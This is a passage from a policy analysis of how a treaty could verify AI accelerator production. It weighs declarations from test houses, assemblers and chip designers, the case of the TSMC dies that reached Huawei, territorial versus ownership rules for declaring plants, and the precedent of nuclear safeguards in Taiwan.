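3. Are there few such sites?
4. Would the site's figures expose a false declaration upstream?

The last question matters most here. Packaging plants already count finished accelerators, so a second count is useful only if it would still be accurate when the packaging plants' count was false.

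| Stage | Every accelerator? | Recognisable? | Few sites? | Exposes a false packaging figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulating film | Nearly | No | Yes | No |
| Substrates | Nearly | Partly | Fairly | Only if inspectors also check scrap |
| Outside testing | No | Yes | Yes, but growing | Yes, for packages sent there |
| Board assembly | Yes, but not at known sites | Yes | Fairly | Only for accelerators sold as usual |
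| Rack assembly | No | Yes | No | Only for accelerators sold as usual |

### Substrates and their insulating film

Substrate makers build up layers of wiring separated by an insulating film. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, reportedly has over 95% of the market for this film. TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026) lists two production bases, in Kawasaki and Gunma, and a third that Ajinomoto plans to open in Gifu in 2032.

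Monitoring the few sites that make the film would not be enough to track accelerator production. The film also goes into processors for PCs and games consoles, and larger substrates with more layers use more of it, so an inspector who knew exactly how much film Ajinomoto had sold could not work out how many accelerators it went into. The two bases also do only part of the work. According to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary*, Ajinomoto makes the varnish itself and outsources the other steps.

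Substrates are easier to relate to accelerators because each package has one. The leading supplier is Ibiden, another Japanese company. SEMIVISION (2024), in *AI Server Build-up Substrate Industry Market Share and Trend*, put Ibiden's share of AI-server substrates at 85% in 2023 and Taiwan's Unimicron's at 10%, and expected Ibiden's share to fall to 55% by 2026. That forecast is now two years old, but Nvidia does use other suppliers. It names Unimicron and Kinsus among its chip partners in Taiwan.

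Ibiden opened its Ono plant in 2025 mainly for AI servers, according to Evertiq's *Ibiden expands IC substrate production with Ono plant* (2025). I-Connect007's *Ibiden Approves ¥500 Billion Electronics Investment, Expands IC Substrate Capacity* (2026) reports that the company is also expanding its Gama plant under a three-year, ¥500 billion programme. According to SemiMedia, Ibiden is expanding AI substrate output across three factories. Adding at least one plant each for Unimicron and Kinsus gives a minimum of about five sites. Ibiden's Philippine plant could stay off the list because, according to Envalith, it mainly serves PCs and general-purpose servers. It is less clear how much of the other plants' work is for accelerators, since AI servers also contain processors and network chips that need substrates.

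An inspector with the package design could recognise a B300 substrate by its pattern of contacts. The substrate maker's deliveries would then give a maximum number of packages, but deliveries of logic dies and memory stacks already give a tighter one. A substrate costs much less than eight memory stacks, so a plant can afford more spare substrates. Any declaration should give the number of substrates rather than their total area. SemiMedia reports that Ibiden's capacity by area will rise 150% from 2024 to 2027, but the number of packages will rise less if each one needs a larger substrate.

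Substrate records would be most useful at Samsung's Cheonan plant, where a substrate maker's invoices might be the only outside evidence of how many packages the plant started. The invoices would count as outside evidence only if Samsung bought the substrates from another group, since one of its own affiliates also makes them.

### Test houses

TVBS News describes four kinds of test done by KYEC, the Taiwanese company that tests Nvidia's chips. Wafer probing finds bad dies before packaging. Final testing checks the finished package against its specification, burn-in uses heat and voltage to expose early failures, and system-level testing imitates real use. In the first quarter of 2026, final testing brought in 58.9% of KYEC's revenue and wafer probing 32.1%, according to Quartr's *King Yuan Electronics Company (2449) Q1 2026 earnings summary*.

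Data-processing chips accounted for 33.9% of that revenue. Accelerators probably accounted for less, because the category should also include ordinary processors. TVBS News reports that KYEC expects AI-related testing to reach two thirds of revenue by 2027. Either the data-processing share is about to double, or "AI-related" includes chips that KYEC now classes as consumer or communications products. An annex would therefore need its own definition of accelerator testing.

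KYEC is also adding sites. In May 2026 it opened a plant in Singapore that can do all four kinds of test. KYEC (2026) lists car chips among its main markets. In July it announced a US plant costing up to $1.4 billion but gave no location, according to Washington Examiner's *Major Taiwan-based chip supplier to Nvidia announces plans to build billion-dollar US* (2026). DIGITIMES reported in October that KYEC's board had approved an advance payment agreement with Nvidia for the US expansion.

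Some accelerators can bypass test houses like KYEC. ASE already probes chips as well as packaging them, and Zeng (2026) expects testing after packaging to be one of ASE's next sources of growth. A packaging company that wanted to hide accelerators could test them itself, or skip burn-in and accept that more would fail early.

When a plant does use an outside test house, the results show how many packages passed, which is the figure a dishonest packaging plant would most want to understate. In the earlier example, declaring a yield of 98% instead of 99% could hide about 60,000 accelerators a year. The test house's own record of passes and failures would reveal the difference. Wafer-probe results would likewise reveal whether a logic fab had exaggerated its scrap. Inspectors should read these results on site, like other yield data.

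### Server assemblers

Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, divide server assembly into three levels. At the first, Wistron and Foxconn are the main suppliers of the boards that carry Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin accelerators. The second is putting the boards into trays, which only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron can automate for Rubin. At the third, many other companies put the trays into racks.

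If the treaty had to cover only one level of assembly, boards would be the best choice. A Rubin board holds two accelerators, so 50,000 boards hold 100,000. Nvidia should have a matching record, because it supplied complete boards to its partners for the GB200 generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers*. But counting these boards would miss some accelerators. A TrendForce forecast in I-Connect007's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* puts servers with GPUs, from all makers, at 69.7% of the year's AI server shipments. Most of the rest use custom chips such as Google's. Inventec and Wiwynn specialise in servers for custom chips, according to TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* for March 2026.

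The number of companies grows quickly after that. NVIDIA (2026) says its partners are building up Rubin production at more than 350 factories in 30 countries. The factory count must include many makers of minor parts, so it is closer to an upper limit on the sites a broad treaty clause would cover than to a count of assembly plants. The same announcement lists 29 companies in full-scale production. About ten mainly sell storage or software, and the other 19 or so build servers, many of them at several plants.

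The largest assemblers depend on accelerators to very different degrees:

- **Quanta:** Servers bring in about 84% of revenue, and AI systems about 80% of that, according to S&P Global (2026). AI systems therefore account for about two thirds of the company's revenue.
- **Wistron:** Servers, mostly for AI, brought in about 70% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to Borecraft's *Pegatron and Wistron see AI server growth lasting past 2026*.
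- **Foxconn:** All cloud and networking products together made up 40% of the business in 2025, according to an AFP report on LexisNexis. Foxconn nevertheless put its share of the AI server market at 40%, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Supplier Foxconn Posts Record Q3 Profit as AI Fuels Growth* (2025).

Revenue doesn't reliably show how many of a factory's servers hold accelerators. S&P Global expects Quanta to ship 3.64 million servers of all kinds in 2026, while TrendForce's April *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) forecasts just over two million AI servers for the whole industry. If Foxconn makes 40% of those, Quanta can make at most 1.2 million, or a third of its servers, assuming both forecasts use the same unit.

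A list of known assemblers would also miss the workshop a secret project would use. Nvidia's chief executive has said that Rubin's cable-free design cuts tray assembly from two hours to five minutes. Chu and colleagues expect smaller companies to manage the assembly without automation. Mounting the accelerators on boards is harder, but a state with a capable electronics industry could do it outside the declared factories.

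### A packaging plant that under-reports by 5%

Suppose a plant starts 102,000 B300 packages and 100,000 of them work, but it declares only 95,000. The other 5,000 would fill one hidden site of the size Scher and Thiergart considered. To account for the dies and memory stacks in those 5,000, the plant reports 7,000 failures instead of 2,000, which lowers its declared yield from 98% to 93%.

The plant might sell the 5,000 through the usual companies, perhaps to evade a cap on production, or send them to a hidden site. Different records would expose the lie in each case.

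| Record | Sold as usual | Sent to a hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| Film deliveries | No usable figure | No usable figure |
| Substrate deliveries | 102,000 | 102,000 |
| Passes at an outside test house | 100,000 | 95,000 if the plant tests the rest itself |
| Accelerators on boards at known assemblers | 100,000 | 95,000 |
| Accelerators in data-centre registers | 100,000 | 95,000 |

Inspectors can't detect the false declaration from the substrate figure in either case, because it equals the 95,000 declared accelerators plus the 7,000 reported failures. If the plant sells the 5,000 undeclared accelerators as usual, the records of the test house, the board makers and the data centres all show 5,000 more than it declared. If it sends them to a hidden site, the assemblers' figures match the false declaration. Only the test house's records could then reveal the discrepancy, and only if the plant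 had sent it all 100,000 accelerators. Otherwise inspectors would have to examine the 7,000 reported failures at the packaging plant.

Totals might not be enough even when the accelerators are sold as usual. If the plant makes 100,000 a month and each takes a month to reach a data centre, about 100,000 are in transit at any time. That is 20 times the 5,000 missing, so a delay of a day or two could explain the difference. Having packaging plants declare serial numbers would solve this problem, because inspectors would find 5,000 numbers in the data-centre registers that no plant had reported.

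### The draft treaty's wider list

The case for including testing and assembly is that accelerators can disappear after they leave the packaging plant. If a plant ships 100,000 and only 98,000 reach data centres, the records of the companies in between are the best way to trace the other 2,000.

But this is a reason to track shipments, not to make every assembler declare its production. The data-centre registers in Article V would already show that 2,000 accelerators were missing, and inspectors could then ask the companies that had handled them. Routine declarations from assemblers would mostly repeat the packaging plants' figures and the registers. They would also reveal how many servers each cloud company was buying.

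Article V also requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, and the technical body must approve the transfer before it goes ahead. If separate sites do each job, an accelerator might be transferred five times, from the packaging plant to a test house, a board maker, a tray maker, a rack assembler and a data centre. TrendForce's forecast of two million AI servers a year is about 5,500 a day, so the technical body would need to approve shipments in bulk or employ a very large staff.

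Adding the 25 factory sites in Taiwan that NVIDIA associates with Rubin's racks would nearly double the list of campuses outside China, and adding the 350 factories worldwide would make it more than ten times as long. Scher and colleagues support their proposal by describing a narrow supply chain, but the description fits fabs, memory and packaging much better than server assembly.

### Records open to inspection

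A better rule would end the list of declarable sites at the packaging plant and require companies further along to keep records that inspectors could ask to see. Test houses would record which packages they received, which passed and where they sent them. Board, tray and rack assemblers would record serial numbers, suppliers and recipients. Substrate makers would keep delivery records by package design, and Ajinomoto would have no duty.

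The annex would not need to name these companies, because each packaging plant would tell inspectors where it sent its accelerators, and each recipient's records would show where they went next. The rule would cover a new server factory in Mexico from its first delivery. Companies could reasonably keep the records for a few years, about as long as an AI chip lasts.

Inspectors could sample these records, as they would sample lots at a fab. In the 5% example, they could pick 60 passing packages at random from the test house's records and look up their serial numbers in the packaging plant's declaration. If the test house had handled all 100,000 packages, the inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one undeclared package, without needing the other 99,940 records.

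The main weakness is that a company could change its records before anyone asked for them, perhaps on its government's orders. To make such changes detectable, each company could send the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of its records every quarter. This short code, computed from the files, reveals nothing about customers but no longer matches the files if someone alters an entry. It would not expose entries that were false from the start. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to help check claims about chip production, and a test engineer or assembly worker might know about a batch that was never recorded.

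Failed packages need a stricter rule because the draft treaty counts a broken AI chip as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. A test house should report how many failed packages it holds and either keep them for inspection, as a packaging plant would, or return them to the plant.

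## Chip designers and design-service firms as declarants

A treaty could also require declarations from companies that own no factory. These would include design-service firms, which turn another company's specification into a chip that a fab can make, and fabless designers such as Nvidia. The designer usually knows what a chip can do and who will end up using it. A fab's operator may know only who ordered the wafer, and a packaging plant's operator may know only where it sent the finished accelerators.

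### What a designer knows

American export controls rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its rating is about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, uses the same family of die with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled. It performs about 148 trillion, so its rating is about 2,400. A fab that counted dies would count the two chips the same way, and only Nvidia could say how many of each it sold.

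Designers also keep sales records that a factory lacks. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, has been under investigation for possible export violations since 2024. Investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed (Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, 2026). If Nvidia had already been declaring its customers, inspectors could have looked up Megaspeed as soon as the investigation began. However, a designer that sells through server makers and resellers may not know the final buyer either.

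Only a chip designer knows all the orders it has placed with its suppliers. Nvidia buys wafers from TSMC and Samsung, and HBM from SK hynix, Micron and Samsung. Each of these four suppliers can report only its own deliveries, so a designer's total could reveal a supplier missing from the register.

### Who orders the main accelerators

Nvidia and AMD each specify, order and sell their own chips. Cloud companies often divide these jobs with other firms. Epoch AI describes Broadcom as Google's long-running partner for TPUs. Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, develops Trainium with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip, a Taiwanese design-service company. The Information reported in March 2025 that Google would also work with MediaTek, which is better known for phone processors.

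| Accelerator | Who specifies it | Design partner | Who orders the wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell, Rubin | Nvidia | None | Nvidia |
| AMD MI350, MI450 | AMD | None | AMD |
| Google TPU | Google | Broadcom; MediaTek for some newer chips | Probably the partner |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon (Annapurna Labs) | Marvell, Alchip | Probably the partner |
| Huawei Ascend | Huawei (HiSilicon, its chip arm) | None known | Huawei; earlier, allegedly, front companies |

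The last column is partly inference, because cloud companies rarely publish these contracts. One piece of evidence is that Epoch AI cannot estimate unsold chips from Google's or Amazon's balance sheet, as it does from Nvidia's, because outside partners handle the manufacturing.

A treaty that required "the designer" to declare would therefore be ambiguous. Suppose TSMC makes the dies for a million TPUs and its order book lists Broadcom as the customer. The declared total would be two million if Google and Broadcom both declared them, and zero if each assumed the other was the designer. Epoch AI assigns the chips to Google because Google designs them and uses them in its own data centres. That is sensible for working out whose demand uses factory capacity, but an inspector who searched TSMC's records for Google might find nothing. Not all of the chips go to Google's data centres. Broadcom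 said in December 2025 that Anthropic had ordered complete racks of TPUs from it.

The American foundry rule has the same ambiguity. Its initial list of approved designers includes both Google's parent company and Broadcom, so it makes no difference which of them counts as the TPU's designer. The list includes Amazon and Marvell, but not Alchip. If Alchip ordered a Trainium die and had authorised status, the fab's duties would depend on who counted as the designer. It would have to report the quantity to the US government every quarter if that was Alchip, but not if it was Amazon.

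An annex could avoid this by giving the main duty to the company that orders the wafers, since the fab can name it. That company would declare the quantity and identify whoever specified the chip. The specifying company would then confirm the quantity and add the chip's performance and destination. If Amazon later began ordering wafers itself, the main duty would pass to Amazon without an amendment to the annex.

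### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to analyze them, published an analysis of a Huawei training card, the Atlas 300T A2. The firm found that TSMC had made the die in the card's processor, the Ascend 910B, which the press had described as a product of SMIC. American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020.

A Taiwanese official cited by Asia Times said TechInsights told TSMC about its findings before publishing them. TSMC opened an investigation and in mid-October stopped shipments to a client in mainland China. Reuters then named the client as Sophgo, a fabless company. Asia Times reported that Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, as did Bitmain, a bitcoin-mining equipment maker that faced the same accusation.

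The number of dies is less certain than their source. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes a CSIS report in which unnamed government officials put the total at more than two million logic dies, all of which Huawei already had. A later CSIS article calls them two million "chips", which could suggest two million accelerators, but Huawei's later 910C uses two dies, so two million dies would make at most a million 910Cs. That maximum is still more than the 800,000 Ascends of all kinds that Epoch AI estimates Huawei produced in 2025.

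Neither TSMC nor Sophgo has published the order documents, so outsiders do not know how the customer described the chip. The customer must at least have presented the design as something other than Huawei's.

TSMC could have learned a good deal from the wafers. Epoch AI puts each die in the 910C at about 665 square millimetres, more than three quarters of the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. About 80 such dies fit on a wafer. If 50 to 85% of them worked, two million good dies would have taken 29,000 to 50,000 wafers, a very large order for a little-known designer. Each die could have held up to 60 billion transistors, at the roughly 90 million per square millimetre typical of TSMC's 7 nm process.

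That would have exceeded the 50 billion in the 2023 American guidance, which applied only to chips with HBM. A fab that sold bare dies would not have seen any HBM. But a die needs wide connections along its edges to use HBM, and TSMC's engineers could have recognised those connections if their contract allowed them to look at the design.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security responded by issuing the foundry rule and adding 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List, 14 of them under China and two under Singapore. In April Reuters reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. The dies were still in use a year after the first discovery, when the teardown described in Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) found them in the 910C.

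The legal gap also took a long time to close. Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that in June 2026 two senators, one from each party, were still asking the administration to stop contract manufacturers from making AI chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in a July letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that the foundry rule had lost its force once the government stopped enforcing the licence requirement behind it. She also asked for every quarterly report that fabs had filed under the rule since May 2025. The request suggests that even a senator who oversees export controls could not tell from public information whether the reporting was working.

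### Manufacturers, designers or both

If manufacturers had been the only declarants, TSMC's return would have included tens of thousands of wafers of very large 7 nm dies for one customer, which might have prompted questions. But if TSMC had believed the customer's description, it could have honestly listed the wafers under "other chips".

A system where only designers declared would have done worse. Huawei had no reason to report an order it was hiding. A front company could have filed a false return or none at all, and inspectors would have had nothing to compare a false return with.

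If both had declared, the customer would have had to register the design and say where the dies would be packaged. Inspectors could then have asked the packaging plant how many it had received. A front company could have named a plant willing to lie for it, but that would have required a second accomplice and consistent records. Otherwise, inspectors would have noticed within a few months that two million dies had no matching packages.

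Matching works best on one simple quantity, the number of dies of each design that the fab delivered in a quarter. Both companies record a delivery, whereas only the fab knows when it finished the wafer. Suppose a designer reports the following for one chip:

| Source | Dies in the quarter |
|---|---|
| Designer: received | 600,000 |
| First declared fab: delivered | 420,000 |
| Second declared fab: delivered | 150,000 |
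| Unexplained | 30,000 |

The 30,000 dies may have been in transit when the quarter began. If the gap persists, the designer may be using an undeclared fab. Conversely, if a fab reports deliveries to a company that has filed nothing, inspectors have found an undeclared designer.

Matching would not catch every kind of cheating:

| What happens | Manufacturers alone | Designers alone | Both, matched |
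|---|---|---|---|
| A front company misdescribes its dies | Might raise questions | Would miss it | Would probably find it |
| An honest designer uses an undeclared fab | Would miss it | Would find it if the designer names its fabs | Would find it |
| A fab makes extra dies without telling the designer | Would miss them | Would miss them | Would miss them |
| A fab and a designer agree on false figures | Would miss it | Would miss it | Would miss it |

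The last case is the most worrying one in China, where Huawei and SMIC answer to the same government. The Bureau of Industry and Security bars companies based in countries under an American arms embargo from its approved list because they could face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information". A treaty could not exclude Huawei on those grounds, because Huawei is one of the companies it most needs to cover. Verifiers would have to check the two declarations against memory deliveries and fab records, as they would if only SMIC declared. The same would apply to an American designer and fab if their government wanted to hide chips.

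Declarations from both sides are still worth having. They would have made the one large known diversion much harder, and most of the extra work would fall on companies that already keep the figures for their accounts.

### Replies to three objections

Requiring designers to file declarations would increase the number of declarants, which is also why the bureau collects its quarterly reports from fabs. Inspectors could identify the designers from lists supplied by each fab of customers whose chips met the treaty's technical test. A company that designed only phone processors would not be listed. The annex could also ask small designers to register each chip and file once a year, and require quarterly reports only from larger ones.

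Any threshold for quarterly reports should apply to the design rather than the company. If companies had to report only above 10,000 accelerators a year, 20 front companies could each order 9,000 and get 180,000 in total without filing a quarterly report. But they would all need the same die, so a fab that compared its mask sets would notice the match.

Shell companies are a more serious problem, because founding one costs very little. Governments also find it hard to keep up with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a rule in 2025 to extend its controls to affiliates of listed companies, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

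A shell company still needs a real fab to make its chips, so a treaty could enforce registration there. The annex could forbid declared fabs to start a wafer of large or advanced dies until the customer had registered. Registration might involve checks like those in the Bureau of Industry and Security's vetting questionnaire. The questionnaire covers whether the designer is a genuine business, whether it appears on government watch lists, and whether there are warning signs, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much. Since November 2026 the bureau has also required foreign foundries to look into customers' direct and indirect owners.

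A well-prepared front company could pass all of these checks. TechInsights uncovered the Huawei dies by taking apart a finished card. Inspectors could do the same every year with accelerators bought on the open market, and compare the dies with the registered masks. This would not detect chips that a state kept for a secret project, but it would make selling diverted dies in ordinary products risky.

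Designers would also object that declarations expose trade secrets. The American system worsens this problem by sending authorised designers' information through the fab, which could be a competitor. Samsung and Intel make chips for other companies as well as selling their own, and Intel's include accelerators. A treaty should have designers file directly with the inspectorate. The fab and the designer could use the same code for each chip, so that clerks could match quantities without seeing the chip's name, performance or customers. Inspectors would open the rest of the file only if the quantities didn't match.

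### Who would be on the list

In December 2026 a list of accelerator designers and design-service firms would include at least these companies:

| Group | Companies |
|---|---|
| Sell accelerators | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Cerebras, Groq, Rebellions |
| Specify chips mainly for their own use | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Tesla |
| Provide design services | Broadcom, MediaTek, Marvell, Alchip |
| Chinese designers | Huawei, Biren, Moore Threads and about a dozen others |

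Tesla is on the list because of its planned AI6 chip. OpenAI, which announced an accelerator with Broadcom in 2025, would have to register before its first wafer entered production. The Chinese total is approximate and is based on Liang and Li's count of 15 chipmakers competing for SMIC's 7 nm capacity.

Outside China, seven corporate groups own the fabs, HBM sites and packaging plants in the earlier registers. Adding the 15 designers and design-service firms would triple the number of declarants to 21, because Intel is on both lists, but would add no sites to inspect. Four of the new declarants, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, would account for most of the output, since together they use most of the world's HBM.

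## Declaring by territory or by ownership

The annex has to make one state responsible for declaring each plant, whichever companies supply the figures. A territorial rule would assign a plant to the state where it stands, and an ownership rule would assign it to the state where its owner is based. Taiwan would declare a TSMC fab in Tainan under either rule. TSMC's fab in Arizona would fall to the United States under the territorial rule and to Taiwan under the ownership rule.

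"Based" needs a definition. Foreign investors hold about 70% of TSMC's shares, so a rule based on shareholders' nationality would not assign the company to Taiwan, and might not assign it to any single state. American export rules offer two other tests. The suspended affiliates rule covers a company if listed entities together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The bureau's November 2026 rule on chip designers also depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

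The headquarters test suits a declaration better because it gives one answer even when no shareholder has a majority. But it has to follow the chain of ownership to the top. SK hynix's plant in Dalian, in north-east China, makes flash memory for Solidigm, a subsidiary headquartered in California. The test would assign the plant to the United States if it stopped at Solidigm, and to South Korea if it continued to SK hynix.

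Applied to the 24 to 29 campuses outside China in the earlier registers, the two rules give these totals:

| Declaring state | By territory | By ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 13 to 15 | 13 to 14 |
| South Korea | 6 to 7 | 5 to 6 |
| United States | 4 | 6 to 9 |
| Ireland | 1 | 0 |
| Japan | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Malaysia | 0 to 1 | 0 |

Declaring by ownership instead of territory would change which government declares a campus in only four to seven cases. The four certain cases are TSMC's Arizona fab, Intel's Irish fab, Micron's Taichung plant and Amkor's Incheon plant. Taiwan would account for about half the campuses under either rule, so neither rule avoids the problem of its status.

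### Six plants under both rules

The difficulties are clearest at plants located in one state and owned by a company from another. Three of the six below are in China, and none of the three is known to make accelerator parts. TSMC's Nanjing fab would qualify if the annex covered the 16 nm class. SK hynix's Wuxi fab would qualify if it covered all advanced DRAM. Samsung's flash-memory plant in Xi'an would qualify only if Samsung made high-bandwidth flash there and the annex covered it.

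| Plant | By territory | By ownership | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | United States | Taiwan | Ownership leaves a gap if Taiwan is outside the treaty |
| Samsung, Texas | United States | South Korea | Korean secrecy law may limit what Samsung tells the host |
| SK hynix, Wuxi | China | South Korea | Chinese law may limit what the plant tells Seoul |
| Samsung, Xi'an | China | South Korea | The same |
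| TSMC, Nanjing | China | Taiwan | Beijing would not let Taipei declare a plant on the mainland |
| Amkor, Incheon | South Korea | United States | Ownership gives Washington figures on a Korean plant it cannot enter |

A treaty that required each party to declare only "its" factories could leave some plants undeclared and others declared twice. If the United States took this to mean factories owned by its companies, and South Korea took it to mean factories on its territory, neither would declare Samsung's Texas plants, because each would expect the other to do so. The two countries would both declare Amkor's Incheon plant, so its accelerators would be counted twice.

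Even a consistent territorial rule misses any plant a company builds in a state that has not joined. A consistent ownership rule would cover that plant, but the owner's state could only demand records from the head office. Inspectors would need the host state's permission to enter the plant.

Ownership also changes more easily than location. SK hynix agreed in 2020 to buy the Dalian plant from Intel, so an ownership rule would have moved the plant from the American declaration to the Korean one. Names can also lag behind ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) still listed the plant as Intel Semiconductor (Dalian).

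### National secrecy laws

South Korea's law on industrial technology lets the trade ministry designate "national core technologies", which include the design and manufacture of advanced DRAM. A company must notify the ministry before exporting one, and needs approval if it developed the technology with state money. Sick former workers wanted workplace safety reports on Samsung's chip plants as evidence, and in 2018 the labour ministry planned to release them. The trade ministry's experts found that the reports contained national core technology, and parliament tightened the limits on disclosure the following year. Such reports describe which processes and chemicals a plant uses and where, so a detailed site declaration could face the same objection.

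Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to punish the unauthorised transfer of "national core key technologies" abroad, with up to 12 years in prison for the most serious cases. These technologies include chipmaking at 14 nm and below and some advanced packaging. The law covers transfers to other countries as well as China. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people under it with taking TSMC's 2 nm secrets to help a Japanese equipment maker.

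Both laws protect technology, so an address or a total number of wafers should normally fall outside them. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked chip companies around the world about their inventories, orders and customers. TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix replied but withheld details of individual customers. A treaty would require more, including lot records and yields, and each party would need to change its law so that managers could show these to inspectors without risking prosecution.

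Plants in China are also subject to Chinese law. Since 2021 a company has needed approval to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement body. *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) reports a draft rule that would require a licence to export the technology for bonding flash-memory wafers. The draft also covers some DRAM technology, but not finished chips. Under an ownership rule, SK hynix might therefore need Beijing's permission to explain a process at Wuxi to its own government. A territorial rule would have the company explain the process to Chinese officials instead, and Seoul might object to that even more.

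### What nuclear and chemical treaties say

Nuclear safeguards mostly follow territory. In the standard agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state accepts checks on nuclear material in all peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". Jurisdiction is the legal power to regulate an activity, and control is the practical power to decide what happens. The phrase about control would cover a reactor that a government ran at a base abroad. It would hardly cover Samsung's Texas plants, because Samsung runs them, not the Korean government. A chip treaty that copied this wording would cover nearly the same plants as a purely territorial rule.

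The Chemical Weapons Convention uses similar wording for the chemical industry. Each state must ensure that people use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes on its territory "or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control". It must also apply its criminal law to its nationals abroad, but this duty does not cover companies.

The convention is broader for the weapons themselves. A state must declare any chemical weapons it owns or possesses, and any in a place under its jurisdiction or control, whoever owns them. If one state has abandoned chemical weapons in another, both must declare them. China and Japan have each declared the munitions that Japanese forces left in China in the Second World War. Here the drafters wanted both declarations, because the state where the weapons were left may find some that the abandoning state has forgotten, and the abandoning state may have records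 of weapons nobody has found.

### How Taiwan came to accept nuclear inspection

Most states do not recognise Taiwan, and it cannot join a United Nations treaty in the usual way. *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) holds that the resolution, adopted in October 1971, settled who represents all of China, including Taiwan. International inspectors have nevertheless worked in Taiwan for decades.

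The arrangement grew out of a 1955 agreement in which the United States promised to supply nuclear equipment and material to the Republic of China, as Taiwan's government calls itself, and kept the right to check that they were used only for peaceful purposes. In 1964 the two governments handed the checking to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in a three-way agreement. On 6 December 1971 they signed its replacement, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972). Days later the agency's board recognised Beijing as China's only representative.

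The inspections then needed some quiet diplomacy. In a 1972 telegram, the Romanian diplomat Aninoiu reported that the IAEA was willing to inspect "in a tacit manner" while keeping Beijing fully informed, and that its director general wanted to discuss the matter in person in Beijing. Canada, which was supplying Taiwan with a research reactor, requested an inspection that autumn and raised the subject with the Chinese foreign ministry, according to summaries of other telegrams at the Wilson Center. The inspections in Taiwan continued after Beijing joined the IAEA in 1984.

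Under the 1971 agreement, the agency keeps an inventory for each government. The inventory for Taiwan includes equipment, facilities and material from the United States, and the nuclear material Taiwan makes with them. It also includes any facility while it contains listed equipment or uses listed material. The two governments jointly notify the agency of each transfer, normally within two weeks of the item's arrival. The agency then has 30 days to add the item to the inventory or explain why it cannot inspect the item.

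While an item is on the inventory, the United States suspends its right to inspect it. If the agency can no longer inspect the item, it comes off the list and the United States regains that right. The agency may then pass on what it knows about the item. Any of the three parties can end the agreement on six months' notice, although inspection of some material continues until the agency releases it.

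Later agreements have extended the arrangement. In 1998 Taiwan agreed by an exchange of letters to the measures in the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, according to *IAEA*, a summary by Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission. The United States ended official relations with Taipei in 1979, so the two now make agreements through formally unofficial offices. The American office is the American Institute in Taiwan, a private nonprofit corporation. These offices concluded the current nuclear cooperation agreement, which took effect in June 2014, according to the Commission's *Taiwan-U.S*.

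The IAEA avoids the question of Taiwan's legal status in its publications. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote. The next footnote disclaims any opinion on the legal status of any territory.

Inspection alone did not keep Taiwan from working towards a nuclear weapon. In 1988 a senior scientist in the programme defected to the United States, which then pressed Taiwan into closing the Canadian reactor. The three-way arrangement drew much of its force from Taiwan's dependence on the United States for reactor fuel and defence.

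### Could the same arrangement work for chips?

Much of the structure of Taiwan's nuclear arrangement would carry over to chip fabs. TSMC's fabs depend on American equipment, as Taiwan's reactors depended on American fuel, and the inventory could list a fab for as long as it contained certain machines. A building at Fab 18 that makes phone chips would then be listed from the day its machines arrived, as it would under a capability test. But TSMC bought its machines commercially, and ASML's lithography machines come from the Netherlands, so there is no single supply agreement to build on and the three parties would have to write one.

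Under the model treaty, Beijing would have a veto, which is far more say than it had in 1971, when it had no vote at the agency. The inspections were already established by the time it joined. Beijing could also claim the right to declare Taiwan's plants itself, but its declaration would be guesswork because it has no access to the plants or their records.

Still, China would gain a good deal from Taiwan's figures, because without them Beijing could not check whether American companies were keeping to an agreement. Beijing already tolerates the nuclear inspections and the footnote. A new agreement with Taipei would be harder for it to accept, since it has become less accommodating. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, and Beijing has kept it out since.

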